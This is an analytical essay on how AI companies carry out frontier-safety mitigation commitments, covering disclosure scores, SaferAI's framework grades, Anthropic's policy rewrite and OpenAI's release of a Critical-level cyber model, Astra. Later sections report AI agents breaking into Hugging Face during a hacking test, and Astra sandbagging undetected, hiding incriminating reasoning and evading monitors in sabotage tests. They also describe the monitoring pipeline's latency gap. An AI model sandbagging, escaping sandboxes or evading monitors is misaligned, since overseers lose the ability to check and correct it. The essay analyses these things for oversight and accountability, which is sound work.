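Companies scored an average of 17% on weight security, compared with 52% across all 30 questions, and this was the lowest average for any of the eight commitments. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two points out of three, and the average implies that Amazon and Google earned one each. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-risk programme.

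These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. The pledge also suited some of the companies poorly, since they did little model development of their own. Meta, Cohere and Nvidia all scored zero, but according to METR, each had a framework that covered weight security by December 2025.

Secrecy about defences can be legitimate, because a company that published the exact settings of its alarms would help a thief avoid them. But Wang and colleagues point out that each question had been answered by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

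In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned controls for protecting its model weights but withheld sensitive details. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason, using a hardware security device and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic would also sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights as traps, whose locations it did not disclose.

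Even a company that wants to be open about thefts can report only the intrusions it has found. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undetected for years.

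## How do outside assessors judge these plans, and what happened when models neared the thresholds?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025, is the most detailed grading of the frameworks so far. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasoning, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

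The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion. The ceiling was 54%, so even Anthropic could gain 20 points by adopting commitments that other companies had already made.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
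| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The part on treating risks is closest to Commitment III. It covers security for model weights, safeguards against misuse, and positive evidence of safety for models that those measures can't make safe enough. The median was slightly higher for this part than for the others, perhaps because most companies can at least list the filters and security measures they use.

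To show that its measures are enough, a company also has to state how much risk it will accept, and every company scored below 25% on this. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Even xAI's numerical limit on answers to restricted queries is only a target for a safeguard, and xAI could meet it without deciding what chance of a catastrophe it would tolerate.

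The researchers call mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", since companies typically described open research directions instead. They also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which left them a lot of discretion over major steps such as pausing development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. These gaps affect Commitment III because a mitigation plan is weak if nobody clearly has the power to hold back a release when the mitigations aren't ready.

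SaferAI concludes that the frameworks help companies improve their own risk management more than they help outsiders hold those companies to account.

SaferAI graded documents, so a company could score badly while doing careful work it hasn't written down, or score well and then ignore its plan. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria follow a risk management proposal that three of the researchers, Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, had helped write, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could lose points.

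I would put less weight on the peer ceiling than on the individual findings.

The ceiling uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so any overly generous grades raise it. It also shows only that each commitment is possible for at least one company, not that a single company could manage all of them at once.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader but less detailed. At the time of SaferAI's study, it had 33 indicators in six areas, and many of the indicators covered safety practices outside the frameworks.

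### Anthropic rewrites its policy

A good score for a written plan doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to the plan when a threshold is close and the mitigations are expensive. Anthropic, which had the highest score, changed its policy within three months of SaferAI's study.

Since 2023, Anthropic's policy had used if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic needed matching safeguards to launch it, and in some cases to train it. These rules implied that Anthropic would have to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. The company defined the ASL-3 safeguards in detail but left those for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

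Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that implication for the higher levels. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and listed the mitigations it plans to pursue regardless of what other companies do. Stronger measures, including RAND's SL4 for model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic argues that the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build without collective action, and cites RAND's doubts about SL5 as an example. Anthropic had hoped that by the time it needed such measures, evidence from its models would have persuaded governments and other companies to act too.

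That evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but it didn't settle the question. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, safety had won little support in the US federal government. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

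These reasons explain why Anthropic might be unable to meet a strict standard. To justify going ahead with a model that doesn't meet one, Anthropic also needs to show that stopping alone would do little good, for example because other companies would soon release equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Like Google's argument for matching other companies' security, this is much less convincing if the company is ahead, because its own model would then be the first to create the danger. Anthropic's announcement doesn't discuss pausing, so it omits the most contentious step in the argument.

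Anthropic arguably broke a promise. If-then commitments are useful mainly because they bind a company when they become hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that could happen. People who trusted the old policy could fairly have expected the company not to build models it couldn't adequately protect. In Anthropic's defence, it had always planned to revise the policy, had never specified what ASL-4 required, and explained the change publicly before reaching the higher levels. But it had agreed to Commitment IV in Seoul, which makes no exception for what competitors do.

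Anthropic replaced the old rules with promises to publish more. It now has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grade its own progress. Every three to six months, it also has to publish a Risk Report that covers any gaps between its protections and what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions. This could give outsiders better evidence than the old safety levels did. However, Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "nonbinding", so it could miss one and carry on.

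### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

Under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for such a model, and its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

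On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, but didn't stop all work on the model.

On 18 August, many of these projects were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, and released it two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

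Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends partly on when Astra "reached" the threshold. If that happened only on 1 September, when OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical, the new safeguards were already in place. But if the rule applied as soon as the model might be Critical, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra in early August until it had specified the safeguards. The stricter reading makes more sense as a precaution, because the other would let a company keep developing a dangerous model until it finished the tests.

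A separate incident makes it hard to know how much training OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone. AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the breach to another unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its research systems.

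### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other networks, and encrypted saved copies of Astra. It also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

OpenAI's new system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

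This monitoring uses a lot of computing, adding roughly 20% to what is needed to run the models it covers. It is also fairly slow for a model that can break into other computers, since an agent could keep working for about an hour if both steps took the full time.

### What OpenAI judged sufficient

OpenAI seems to have been cautious in classing Astra as Critical. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer running it. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Tests by the security company Irregular were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for the lower classification.

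The decision that Astra's safeguards were sufficient is harder to check because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) only summarizes the internal Safeguards Report, leaving out details that could help attackers.

According to the summary, OpenAI retested known jailbreaks, and none of the reported cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. Its automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations against them. Four outside companies also attacked the safeguards. They had more information than an ordinary user about why the system blocked them, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

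This is fairly strong evidence against jailbreaks that work across many tasks and leave the model's abilities intact, but weaker evidence against a narrow jailbreak that helps an attacker with one important step. OpenAI expects some general jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them hard to find.

OpenAI also relies heavily on vetting users. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an exploit, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%. Defenders need this ability to confirm which flaws are dangerous, but an attacker who took over an approved account would gain it too. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual members of the defender programme to turn on stronger account security.

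A more worrying weakness of the monitoring is that Astra can sometimes evade it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks set by testers.

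OpenAI points out that these results mostly come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misaligned behaviour. But monitoring is supposed to be the backup if the model behaves worse than it did in testing, and such a model might have a reason to hide its reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that not observing failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

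OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same phrase it uses for models at the lower High threshold. Its public summary describes the measures and test results but doesn't set a measurable standard that the next Critical model would have to meet.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, appears to remain current. It contains no specific safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI released its first Critical model under a framework that had none. Axios reported that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, and the new version could add such safeguards. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it thinks companies should require before continuing frontier training.

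### Low risk because of limited capabilities

In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

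The remaining risk R(k, c) depends on the model's capability k and the strength of its mitigations c. METR's review suggests that R was low mainly because k was low. Anthropic could therefore be within its threshold without having shown that its mitigations could keep it there. If the next model is much more capable and c stays the same, R could exceed the threshold even if none of the existing mitigations fail.

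Commitment III is about mitigations, so low risk from a weak model is limited evidence that a company can fulfil it. Low risk is better evidence once a model is capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI reached that point for cyberattacks with Astra, and could no longer rely on the model being too weak.
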